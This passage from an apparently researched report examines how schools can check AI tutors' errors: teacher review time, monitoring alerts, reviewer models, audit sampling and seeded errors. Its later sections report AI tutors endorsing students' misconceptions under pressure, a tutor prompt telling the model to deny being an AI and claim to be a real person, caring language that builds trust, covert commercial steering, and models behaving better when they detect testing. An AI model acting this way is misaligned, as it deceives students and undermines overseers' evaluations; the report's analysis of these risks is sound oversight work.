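About a third of the summaries had at least a minor problem with accuracy. In a class of 30, that would be about ten summaries, and a teacher would have to open the chats to find out which ones. Most of the problems were probably small, since only four summaries failed outright on more than one measure. But teachers rated the summaries, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they read the whole conversation first. A teacher who read only the summary could notice a confusing sentence but couldn't tell whether something had been left out.

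Some errors could send a teacher to the wrong student. When students were curious and testing the AI's abilities, the reports on individual students tended to describe them as less engaged and in need of extra academic help. The conversation summaries also had trouble with students who were frustrated with the AI, though a teacher would particularly want to know about them.

*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides the full chats by default. A second AI summarises each session and lists possible risks, such as a student copying and pasting answers. The researchers tried it with records of 230 sessions from 22 students in a university programming class. If each session contained eight AI messages, reading all the AI messages at ten seconds each would take about five hours.

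Six instructors explored the dashboard for about half an hour and rated it an average of 4.67 out of 5 for saving time. They expected it to save time, but nobody timed them doing the job. Hiding students' chats from instructors is justified because students who feel watched may stop asking honest questions, but it also makes a wrong summary harder to catch.

In a later analysis of the Colleague AI pilot, Liu and colleagues examined 1,479 conversations and found that fewer than 1% were substantially off track, but 38% involved less demanding thinking than the teacher had planned. A dashboard that listed only off-topic students would give the teacher very little to read, but it would miss the more common problem.

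### How many alerts arrive, and how many are false?

Alerts seem to take the least work of any form of supervision, but the amount depends on what triggers them. Securly, a company that monitors students' internet use for schools, has published some of the few large counts for AI chats. Its *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) reports 24,174 student prompts flagged for possible self-harm, violence or bullying, about one for every 50 conversations. A newer count, *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days*, gives a similar rate, with 47,429 flagged prompts across its 1,454 districts, an average of about one alert every four days per district.

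Figures in Securly's first report work out to about 39 flagged prompts per 1,000 conversations on ChatGPT, but only 1.3 per 1,000 on the company's own school chatbot. Students may take personal problems to ChatGPT more often, or the systems may detect them differently. At the lower rate, a class of 30 would produce about one alert every 25 lessons.

A broader trigger would produce far more alerts. About 20% of the conversations broke a district's rules on AI use, nearly always because a student wanted the AI to do an assignment. If the teacher got an alert for each of these, a class of 30 would produce about six per lesson.

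Securly's reports don't show how many of the safety flags were false alarms. The company flagged 2% of AI interactions but only 0.4% of internet searches. Its chief executive said it was too early to explain the gap, but noted that the company had spent years improving its system for searches, while its work on AI chats was brand new (Klein, 2026, *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*).

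Better evidence on false alarms comes from software that monitors everything students write on school accounts, not just AI chats. One product, Gaggle, sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, or about four a day. Officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Chats with an AI tutor about essays or history homework could easily trigger similar false alarms.

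False alarms hurt students as well as staff. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee who spent a night in jail after monitoring software flagged an offensive joke. But ignoring alerts is dangerous too. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

Districts receive very different numbers of alerts. The safety programme in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district, were the subject of alerts in one year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a republished news investigation. The districts may count different things, so a school can't use either figure to predict its own workload.

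### Who answers at night?

Students use AI tutors for homework, so some alerts will arrive when no teacher is at work. Gaggle employs reviewers who check each flagged item before the company contacts the school. Fortune (2025) reports that the company phones school officials if a student seems to be in immediate danger, and that in rare cases where nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student. One school counsellor in Vancouver received three or four alerts a month that had passed this screening.

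The counsellor can manage that number because the company's reviewers have already done much of the reading. A school that sends an AI tutor's alerts straight to a teacher's inbox doesn't have to pay for those reviewers, but an alert sent at 11 p.m. may go unread until morning. The school also needs a plan for weekends, holidays and days when that teacher is off sick.

### Reading less and reading enough

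Schools want AI tutors to save work, but they also want a teacher to catch the errors. These aims conflict because the quickest way to save time is to read less of the tutor's output. The colleges and universities in Jisc's marking pilot faced the same conflict.

A teacher can save time by reading fewer messages or by reading them faster. Reading a 5% sample of the 240 messages cuts the time from 40 minutes to 2, but how well the sample finds errors depends on how common they are. Reading all 240 at five seconds each takes 20 minutes and looks more thorough, but the teacher has even less time to compare each message with the student's work. Neither the Eedi simulation nor the Colleague AI pilot measured how many more errors teachers miss when they hurry.

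A school should decide how much time it can give to supervision before it chooses a method. With ten minutes per lesson, a teacher could read 60 of the tutor's messages at ten seconds each, which is a quarter of the class's conversations. By rotating through the class, the teacher would read a full chat from each student about once every four lessons. That is often enough to notice a student who keeps getting stuck, but the teacher would never read the other three quarters of the messages students receive.

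## Which checks catch an AI tutor's errors?

Software can catch most wrong maths when it has the correct solution to compare with the tutor's draft. No check has been shown to work as well on errors that depend on what a student wrote or needed to hear. People catch some of these errors. In one experiment, students rejected more flawed AI suggestions when they had to write down a reason for each decision. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments and stored data, so a school can't yet look up how many errors a check would catch in its own classrooms.

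A check's value depends on its detection rate, its false alarm rate (the share of good messages it stops) and the human time it takes. The detection rate alone is misleading, because a check that blocked every message would catch every error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages contain an error, and a check catches 90% of the errors but also stops 10% of the good messages. It stops 9 bad messages and 99 good ones, so a teacher who reviews every stopped message will find nothing wrong with more than nine in ten. False alarms do less harm if the software has the tutor write another draft, since the student only waits a little longer.

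### How a second model reviews a draft

*Dean of LLM Tutors* describes an automated reviewer for comments on students' assignments. It works in four steps.

1. The tutor model writes one or more drafts.
2. A second model receives the assignment, the student's work, the draft and a rubric with 16 items.
3. It rates six qualities of the content, such as specificity and tone, from 0 to 2. It then gives yes-or-no answers on seven teaching features, such as whether the draft suggests a next step, and on three kinds of false content. A draft can contradict the assignment or the student's work, contradict itself, or contradict known facts.
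4. The software releases the best draft, or returns it to the tutor model for another attempt.

LearnLM's misquoted "Certain" would count as contradicting the student's work, but the reviewer can detect this only if its prompt includes the student's real answer. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* includes a prompt for a similar checker. That prompt contains the whole conversation, the correct solution and a note on whether the student was right. The checker uses these to judge whether the tutor invented something about the student's work or the task, or gave incorrect feedback.

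*Dean of LLM Tutors* tests the scoring in step 3 but not the full cycle. To protect students' privacy, the team had a model write imitations of real computer science coursework. Eight OpenAI and Google models commented on 200 of these, and three researchers labelled the comments. The team used 100 of the labelled comments to train a version of GPT-4.1 and kept others for testing.

| Reviewer | Accuracy, all 16 items | Accuracy, false content | Kappa, false content |
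| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 with the rubric only | 73.4% | 80.7% | 0.12 |
| o3-pro with the rubric and examples | 74.3% | 86.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 after training | 79.8% | 81.3% | 0.36 |
| Human coders, average | 78.3% | 89.7% | 0.70 |

The trained GPT-4.1 matched the human coders overall but fell well short of them on false content, the part that matters most for a safety check. Its 81.3% accuracy there sounds better than it is. Most comments contain nothing false, so a reviewer that always answered "no" would usually be right. Kappa corrects for this:

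kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Based on the trained model's figures, chance alone would produce about 71% agreement, so the model got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Even these results may overstate how well o3 and o3-pro did as reviewers, because the human coders could look at those models' labels when judging false content, which may have influenced them. The comments were also about university programming, and OpenAI has since replaced all the models that served as reviewers.

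The paper doesn't report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and it leaves measuring missed risks to future work. It recommends automated review as a safeguard, with periodic human audits, which is about as much as the results support.

### Maths with a known answer

Automated checks do better at judging whether a worked solution is right. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026), a checking model received each problem with a reference answer and a complete solution. It had to reject solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Its verdict matched the majority of human judges on 192 of 200 solutions (96%).

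False alarms become a problem when the checker has no answer key. *RIDE* (2025) had GPT-5-mini judge solutions to 2,000 maths questions. For solutions from one model, 98% of those that GPT-5-mini accepted were correct, but it rejected 21% of the correct ones. These figures and its overall accuracy of 85.7% imply that it caught about 97% of the wrong solutions. A tutor with this checker would rarely send a wrong solution but would rewrite about a fifth of the correct ones. Some of those rewrites might be worthwhile, because the researchers suspect that some rejected solutions had minor errors on the way to a correct answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 had lower overall accuracy as a checker.

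AI tutors often send hints and questions that contain no solution to check, such as "What does a probability of 0.9 tell you?" Finding a student's mistake is also a different task from confirming that a solution is correct. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models fail at spotting errors even when given the solution.

Some checks don't need a second language model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes simple rules that test a model's work while it is still reasoning, for example by confirming that its arithmetic is consistent. Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds, too short for a student to notice, although the model needs more time if it has to revise its work. These rules can't establish whether the solution answers the right problem, so a tutor that correctly adds 2 and 3 when the student should be finding a common denominator would pass.

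*LeanTutor* (2026) describes a tutor for mathematical proofs that uses a language model for the conversation and a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, for the reasoning.

### Why two models can miss the same error

Suppose a tutor makes an error in 1% of its messages and a reviewing model misses 20% of errors. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of messages reach students with an error. But if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the tutor, it might miss 80% of the tutor's errors, and 0.8% of messages would reach students with an error. A developer who tested the reviewer on another model's mistakes would underestimate how many errors get through.

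If the tutor and the reviewer are similar models, they learned from similar text and can share a misconception. They can also share a faulty prompt. If the answer key in that prompt lists the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, both may accept 2.

Chen and colleagues' study of tutors' praise provides some evidence that models share errors. Before the experiment with people, they had three OpenAI models vote on whether each piece of praise was effective. Individually, the models were right 84.7%, 87.0% and 88.4% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time, but it was right 88.9% of the time, barely better than the best single model. Some of the apparent shared errors may have been cases where the human label was debatable, but real reviews of teaching also have this problem.

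The same concern applies to the trained reviewer in *Dean of LLM Tutors*. It labelled 19.5% of the feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, as containing false content, but only 1% of the feedback from GPT-4.1, the model it was built on. GPT-4.1 was probably the better tutor, but the reviewer may also have missed the kinds of errors that GPT-4.1 makes. A person would have to reread the feedback to find out.

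A student's wrong answer can mislead both models as well. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) describes a study in which five language models helped simulated students check their work. When a student mentioned an incorrect answer, the models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. A reviewer that reads the whole conversation is exposed to the same wrong answer and to the tutor's agreement with it.

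Developers can reduce the risk by using a reviewer from a different company, or by having the reviewer solve the problem before it reads the conversation. A calculator or theorem prover is safer where one applies, because it isn't trained on the same text.

### How many messages does an audit need?

A random audit is a form of later review in which someone reads a sample of the messages. Let *e* be the share of messages with an error and *d* the reviewer's detection rate. The chance that any one message leads the reviewer to find an error is *e* × *d*. The chance of finding nothing in *n* messages is (1 − *ed*)ⁿ, so

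chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *ed*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a school needs this many messages:

| Share of messages with an error | Reviewer who catches every error | Reviewer who catches half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At ten seconds a message, reading 299 messages takes about 50 minutes and reading 598 takes about 100. That is manageable once a term, but a quick look during one lesson is unlikely to catch an error. If 1% of a class's 240 messages contain errors and a teacher reads 12 messages, they have only an 11% chance of finding an error, even if they spot every one they read.

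How much a clean audit shows depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in 299 messages, the school can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the school can be equally confident only that the rate is below 2%. The audit alone doesn't show what share the reviewer catches.

The formula also assumes that the school draws each message at random and that errors occur independently. One bad answer key could cause errors in thirty chats on the same afternoon and none for the rest of the month. Reading 40 whole conversations is more convenient than reading 320 scattered messages, but it can give a less precise estimate of the overall error rate, because errors tend to cluster within conversations. A reviewer can draw single messages and then read enough of the preceding conversation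 to understand each one.

An audit protects the students whose messages nobody read only if someone acts on the errors it finds. Massachusetts had people rescore a tenth of its machine-scored essays and still sent out about 1,400 faulty scores.

### Measuring the reviewer with seeded errors

Planting known errors in an AI tutor's messages makes it possible to estimate what share of errors a teacher catches. If a teacher finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%. If the same teacher finds 6 real errors in 1,000 messages, the true number is probably closer to 10.

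Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If 60 of 100 seeds are found, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. One teacher would have to spread 100 seeds over months to keep them from becoming a large part of the workload, so a district might combine results from several teachers.

Seeded errors have to resemble real mistakes. A teacher who spots "2 + 2 = 5" every time may still approve a misquoted answer or a good explanation of a misconception the student doesn't have. Seeded errors should also never reach students, so under prior approval the software has to hold back a seeded message even after the teacher approves it.

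Teachers who know that errors have been planted may read more carefully, which is useful but raises the measured detection rate above what it would otherwise be. Researchers have planted errors in several experiments with teachers, tutors and students, but there seem to be no published results from schools that do this in their everyday reviews of an AI tutor. There also seem to be no published detection rates for prior approval. The Eedi trial, for instance, recorded what tutors changed but not what they missed.

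### Making reviewers think before they approve

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's output can compare the two. In the praise experiment, seeing the AI's wrong verdict made tutors more likely to be wrong, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether judging first prevents this. The medical experts who estimated tumour cells before seeing an AI's estimate still gave up some correct judgments.

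Judging first takes time, but so does reading the explanations that many AI products offer instead. Tutors took an average of 6.7 seconds to judge a piece of praise on their own and 5.9 seconds with only the AI's verdict. Adding a written explanation from the AI raised the average to 10.3 seconds without significantly improving accuracy. An independent judgment seems a better use of that extra time. In a chat, the teacher could briefly note the student's mistake, such as "added the denominators", before opening the AI's draft. That would be enough to expose a wrong diagnosis without writing a whole reply.

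Another approach is to ask students to write down why they accept or reject the AI's suggestions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this with 129 students on a university data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws: an invented theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a wrong interpretation of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. All students had to accept or reject each suggestion, and a randomly assigned group also had to explain each decision briefly.

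| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed suggestions rejected | 35% | 59% |
| Sound suggestions rejected | 19% | 14% |
| Median time for all eight, among students who didn't accept everything | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

Writing a reason raised the detection rate by 24 percentage points. Students also rejected slightly fewer sound suggestions, though that drop could be due to chance. But they still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were thin, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the comment "Not really necessary", which was the right decision but hardly shows that they had found the flaws.

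Writing reasons would take a lot of time in a busy lesson. A teacher working at the students' pace of about 37 seconds per decision would need almost two and a half hours to justify approving 240 messages. Written reasons are more practical for a few decisions with lasting consequences, such as accepting an AI's suggested grade. Teachers may also respond differently from students who are revising their own work, and an AI tutor's messages won't be wrong half the time.

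The experiment also shows why seeds need checking. Tao and colleagues reviewed 152 of the suggestions by hand and found that five of the supposedly sound ones had problems, including a complaint about a writing fault that wasn't in the student's draft. A reviewer who correctly rejected that suggestion would have been marked as raising a false alarm.

The evidence for training teachers is weaker. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham (2025) reports that teaching people about a model's typical failures helped them predict where it would go wrong, but did not improve the accuracy of the person and the AI working together. A school could reasonably show teachers real examples of misquoted answers and wrong diagnoses, then use seeded errors to test whether the training helped.

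### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Routing by confidence saves time by letting the AI decide cases where it is likely to be right. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

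If the AI gives a statement a probability *p* of being true, its answer will be right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. The researchers measured how often people who could see *p* were right at each value. A person should decide wherever people do better than the AI alone. At a probability of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. People did better than the AI between about 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range they did worse, mainly because they were too confident in their own information.

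The researchers then tested several arrangements with new participants.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People judge everything without the AI's assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the AI's assessment | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest and see its assessment | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
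| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest without its assessment | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Sending people only the uncertain cases improved accuracy and cut their time by more than half. Showing them the AI's assessment of those cases made no detectable difference. If this result carries over to classrooms, a school could hide the AI's suggested mark from the teacher on uncertain answers and lose little.

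The closest match in schools is marking practice questions that have a right answer. A developer can collect thousands of marked answers, use them to adjust the AI's confidence, and find where teachers do better. An AI tutor's chat messages fit much less well because a hint is not simply true or false, developers seldom have thousands of labelled hints, and a tutor may have no reliable way to estimate its confidence that it has understood a student. A teacher also knows the subject and the class, so the range in which teachers do better than the AI could be much wider.

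The experiment also counted every mistake equally. When the AI rates a statement 90% likely to be true, one in ten such statements is false, and under this arrangement no person checks any of them. That may be acceptable for a practice quiz but not for a final grade. In Texas, human scorers review a random sample of answers as well as those the scoring engine scores with low confidence, so some of its high-confidence mistakes may reach a person.

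### Can students report the errors?

Students already read every message from the tutor, so relying on them to report errors takes almost none of a teacher's time until a report arrives. But the students who most need a tutor are often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a test in which 177 college students and adult learners studied introductory statistics with a chatbot that sometimes made planted errors. They had an online textbook, a search engine, a report button under each reply and a small bonus for reporting problems. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Their accuracy on the affected practice problems was 25–30%, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made no errors. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, the source of these figures,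 calls the study a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups might explain part of the gap in accuracy.

Learners who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported more errors. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots correctly reported fewer. A school that relied on students' reports would therefore hear least from some of the students who needed help. A later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), attributes missed errors to too much trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

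Students do better when finding errors is the assignment. *VArsity* (2025) reports that 30 power engineering students looked for three errors in a ChatGPT answer. Eleven found all three, seven found none, and the average detection rate was 56%. One student first solved the problem independently and got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, so solving a problem first doesn't help a reviewer who makes the same mistake.

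Whether a check catches an error also depends on the kind of error. Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily notice from convincing explanations that teach something false. A student will probably object when an answer of €0.30 is marked wrong because the answer key lists 30 cents, but a student who reads a fluent, incomplete account of correlation has no reason to object.

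Reports are much more useful when many students see the same error. If each of 30 students has an independent 15% chance of reporting a mistake on a worksheet, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A mistake in a private chat has only one reader, so a report button is a good check on shared materials but a poor one on individual tutoring. The Stevens account gives no false-alarm rate, so a school can't predict how many reports would be groundless.

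### Testing before release

Vendors and schools can test a tutor on thousands of sample conversations before any student uses it. The tests take no lesson time and can include situations a teacher might not see for months. By the audit formula, testers still need about 3,000 messages to be likely to catch an error that occurs once in 1,000, even with perfect marking. A language model usually does the marking, and it can miss errors.

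The test also has to count vague teaching as a failure, as well as factual errors. In their fairness benchmark, Zhao and colleagues credit a tutor with recognising a mistake only if its question targets the actual error, so "Can you go through your steps again?" doesn't count. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), which tests maths tutoring for younger students, classifies 4.8% of failures as factual errors and 23.4% as vague questions that avoid teaching, so a test that checked only facts would miss most of the failures.

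Records of real use can show what to test next. Liu and colleagues studied chatbots built by college educators and had an AI judge look for 29 kinds of failure in stored conversations. They then added instructions based on the results, which cut the average number of targeted failures per conversation from 1.4 to 0.5. Pre-release tests are also well suited to paired comparisons that look for bias.

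Some 2026 models show signs of detecting when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card reports such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, for example. A tutor may therefore behave better in a test than in a lesson. A school can ask the vendor to repeat the tests after each change to the model or prompt and to publish the failures along with the average score.

### Which check suits which error?

The table rates each check by the kinds of error it can catch. Most entries are judgments based on how the check works, because researchers have measured few combinations of check and error. The table excludes advance limits because they mainly reduce how often a tutor gives answers away and do not find errors afterwards.

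| Check | False statement | Misread answer or wrong diagnosis | Answer given away | Unequal feedback | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules or a theorem prover | Strong in maths and formal proofs | Can catch a misquoted answer, but not a wrong diagnosis | Can catch an exact match with the answer | Weak | None per message |
| Second model with the correct solution | Strong for worked maths; uncertain elsewhere | Partial, if it has the student's work | Partial | Weak when it reads one message at a time | None per message |
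| Teacher approves each message | Partial; better if the teacher judges first | Partial, if the student's work is on screen | Partial; needs the earlier conversation | Weak | High |
| Random audit by a teacher | Good for estimating how often it happens; misses unread messages | Same, but needs the student's work | Same, but needs the whole chat | Weak without paired comparisons | Low to moderate |
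| People review uncertain cases | Misses confident errors | Weak if the tutor is confident in its misreading | Weak, because the answer may be correct | Weak | Low to moderate |
| Student reports | About 15% in one study; better for shared materials | Partial for misquotes, weak for diagnoses | Weak, because the student may welcome the answer | Weak | Low |
| Tests before release | Strong for frequent errors, weak for rare ones | Partial; depends on realistic student work | Good, if test students keep asking | Strong with paired comparisons | None during lessons |

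## Could an AI tutor manipulate students, and would anyone notice?

An AI tutor could manipulate students even if nobody intended it to, and a teacher who read its messages one at a time would probably miss it. In a 2026 test, two leading models endorsed a misconception in about one in seven replies to simulated students who pressed them to agree. There seem to be no published figures on how often teachers, monitoring software or independent auditors detect manipulation by AI tutors in classrooms.

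### Manipulation, error and encouragement

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a student's judgment. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on honest arguments that a person can weigh and accept. They also discuss unintended manipulative effects, such as dependence on a chatbot optimised for engagement. Researchers disagree about exactly where persuasion becomes manipulation.

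Suppose a student says that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. If the tutor accepts this because it miscalculated, it has made an error. If it writes "Good start! Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?", that is ordinary encouragement. The message is friendly and gives the student a reason to think again, because the total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

Now suppose the tutor corrects the student, the student replies "please don't tell me I'm wrong", and the tutor writes that 2/5 is a great way of seeing it. The student takes this as confirmation, although nothing has changed except that the student asked not to be told they were wrong. This is manipulation by the definition above, and it sounds kinder than the correction did.

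Changing a student's mind isn't manipulative in itself. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points among 2,190 people, and the effect persisted two months later. Teachers hope for a similar effect when they argue against a misconception.

### Agreeing with wrong answers

Flattery and undeserved agreement, which researchers call *sycophancy*, come mainly from training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

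Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested how two models tutored simulated students in six subjects. In each conversation, the student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back in one of three ways. The researchers then scored the tutor's second reply. The table shows how often the tutor endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction in that reply.

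| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used advanced terms that didn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cited an authority, such as "my notes say I'm right" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor to spare their feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |

In the fractions example, a student might use the first tactic by claiming to be taking the "mediant", a real operation that adds the numerators together and the denominators together, but isn't how to add fractions. GPT-5.2 was good at resisting this sort of argument but worse at resisting a plea, so a model that reasons well may still give in to an upset student. *Check My Work?* (2025), which also simulated students, reports that more capable models tend to be less sycophantic. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models that Kasneci and Kasneci tested.

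The overall rate of sycophantic replies was 14.1%, but this may be an underestimate. Two AI judges scored every reply, and the researchers settled the cases where the judges disagreed. The researchers also reread 98 replies that both judges had passed and reclassified 10 as sycophantic. If the same share of all the replies that both judges passed were sycophantic, the overall rate would be about 23%. That estimate depends on a small sample and on the researchers' view of when tact becomes sycophancy.

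Softening a correction is sometimes good teaching. A student who feels humiliated may stop trying, and a tutor may have good reason to follow the notation in a teacher's notes. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this, and count a warm or cautious reply as a failure only if it validates or substantially blurs a student's misconception after the student has pressed for agreement.

Two experiments with adults suggest how sycophancy could affect learning. Bo and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates aged 20 to 23 to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with each of two chatbots. They instructed one chatbot to be sycophantic. The other, without that instruction, usually corrected mistaken ideas. Students achieved 4.8% of the possible improvement with the sycophantic chatbot and 49.3% with the other. Even so, 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and students rated them equally helpful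 and reliable.

The researchers exaggerated the sycophancy on purpose, so the gap shows how much damage sycophancy can do, not how much an ordinary chatbot does. It also shows that the company or school that sets up the tutor can make it sycophantic with a written instruction.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) used an ordinary GPT-4o. Sixty adults (average age 50) ranked items by their usefulness in a survival scenario, discussed the ranking with the AI and then ranked them again. The AI's advice tended to repeat their mistakes, and the more it repeated, the worse their final rankings were. Teaching people about sycophancy and how to ask for criticism made the AI less likely to put a misplaced item in the same wrong position, but didn't reduce the overall share of mistakes that carried over.

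A language model is more likely to write words that are already in the conversation, including a student's wrong answer. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that this, rather than a tendency to please, may be why an AI tutor agrees with wrong answers. If so, giving the model the correct solution, as Eedi did, may help more than training it to be less agreeable.

### "Claire the tutor"

False claims about being human usually come from the operator's instructions, as in the Eedi trial. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* publishes the prompt that LearnLM received. The sample version names the model "Claire the tutor", instructs it not to let students know it is a bot, and bans the words "bot" and "AI" from its replies. Its example replies to rude students include the reminder that "you are speaking to a real person!"

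The students, aged 13 to 15, knew that their tutors might use AI but couldn't tell when. There is a reasonable case for hiding this in a trial, because students who knew which chats involved AI might have tried less hard or trusted the answers less, and the researchers couldn't have separated that reaction from the quality of the tutoring. A qualified teacher also read every message and took responsibility for it, so each conversation involved a real person. The prompt contained two instructions to let students go if they wanted to leave, and it wasn't designed to hold their attention.

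The objection to the instructions is that they went further than the trial needed. Students had agreed to a tutor who might use AI, which is different from an AI that has a human name and is told to deny being an AI. If a student sincerely asked "are you a bot?", the AI was supposed to give a misleading answer. The researchers could have kept the comparison fair by having every tutor, human or AI, reply that the study doesn't reveal who drafts the messages.

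The "real person" reminder is harder to defend than the silence. It is meant to make a rude student behave better by encouraging the student to believe they have been rude to a human who wrote the messages. The reminder was partly true because a teacher was supervising. If a school copied the prompt into a tutor that nobody supervises, the reminder would be false, and the school couldn't justify it as part of an experiment.

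Prior approval gave no protection here, because the tutors were approving messages written in a persona the trial's designers had chosen. Outsiders know about the instruction only because Google and Eedi published it. Students are unlikely to realize on their own that an AI is writing to them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

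### Emotional pressure to keep chatting

A chatbot can keep a user talking by implying that it cares about them or will be hurt if they leave. The most likely cause is the business model, because some companies earn more when people chat for longer. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of general users, argues that companies keep people on companion apps by making the chatbot seem invested in a relationship, which plays on attachment and guilt. A tutoring company has a weaker form of this incentive if it has to show schools high usage figures.

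The best evidence on school-age children concerns a chatbot's conversational style rather than pressure. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 online, along with their parents. Each read two short conversations in which a chatbot advised a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The advice was similar in both, but one chatbot wrote lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you", while the other was supportive but stated that AI doesn't experience feelings.

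Among adolescents who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the chatbot that claimed to care, 13.8% preferred the other and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents also preferred the caring one, but by a smaller margin (53.4% to 28.8%). On a five-point scale, adolescents rated the caring chatbot higher for trust (3.95 against 3.64) and emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83), but they didn't rate either as significantly more helpful. Claiming to care therefore raised trust without making the advice clearly more useful, which is a reason to worry about such claims even when the advice is good.

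Adolescents who preferred the caring style had weaker family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the other style. Their anxiety scores were about 6 points higher, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. The students who most enjoy a tutor's affection may therefore be most at risk of relying on it. But the participants only read conversations, so the study didn't measure whether anyone became dependent. It also can't show whether anxiety causes the preference.

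Developers can remove much of this language. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically gives users this version if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version avoids romantic language and implied feelings.

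### Contested topics and products

An AI tutor's training or its operator's instructions can slant how it presents a contested topic, even if everything it tells students is true. For example, a tutor helping with an essay on whether social media harms society could suggest three good arguments for one side and one weak argument for the other.

In an experiment summarised by Bengio and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions. Their views moved 13 percentage points in the direction of the bias, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. In another experiment, conversations with AI about policy issues moved the views of 76,977 people by about 12 points. Neither experiment tested school students. The effect may be smaller in a classroom, where students also hear from their teacher and each other, but an AI tutor that helps with essays works much like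 the writing assistant in the first experiment.

An AI tutor may steer students commercially because of the business model behind it, usually by following the operator's instructions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 adult eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored.

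| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

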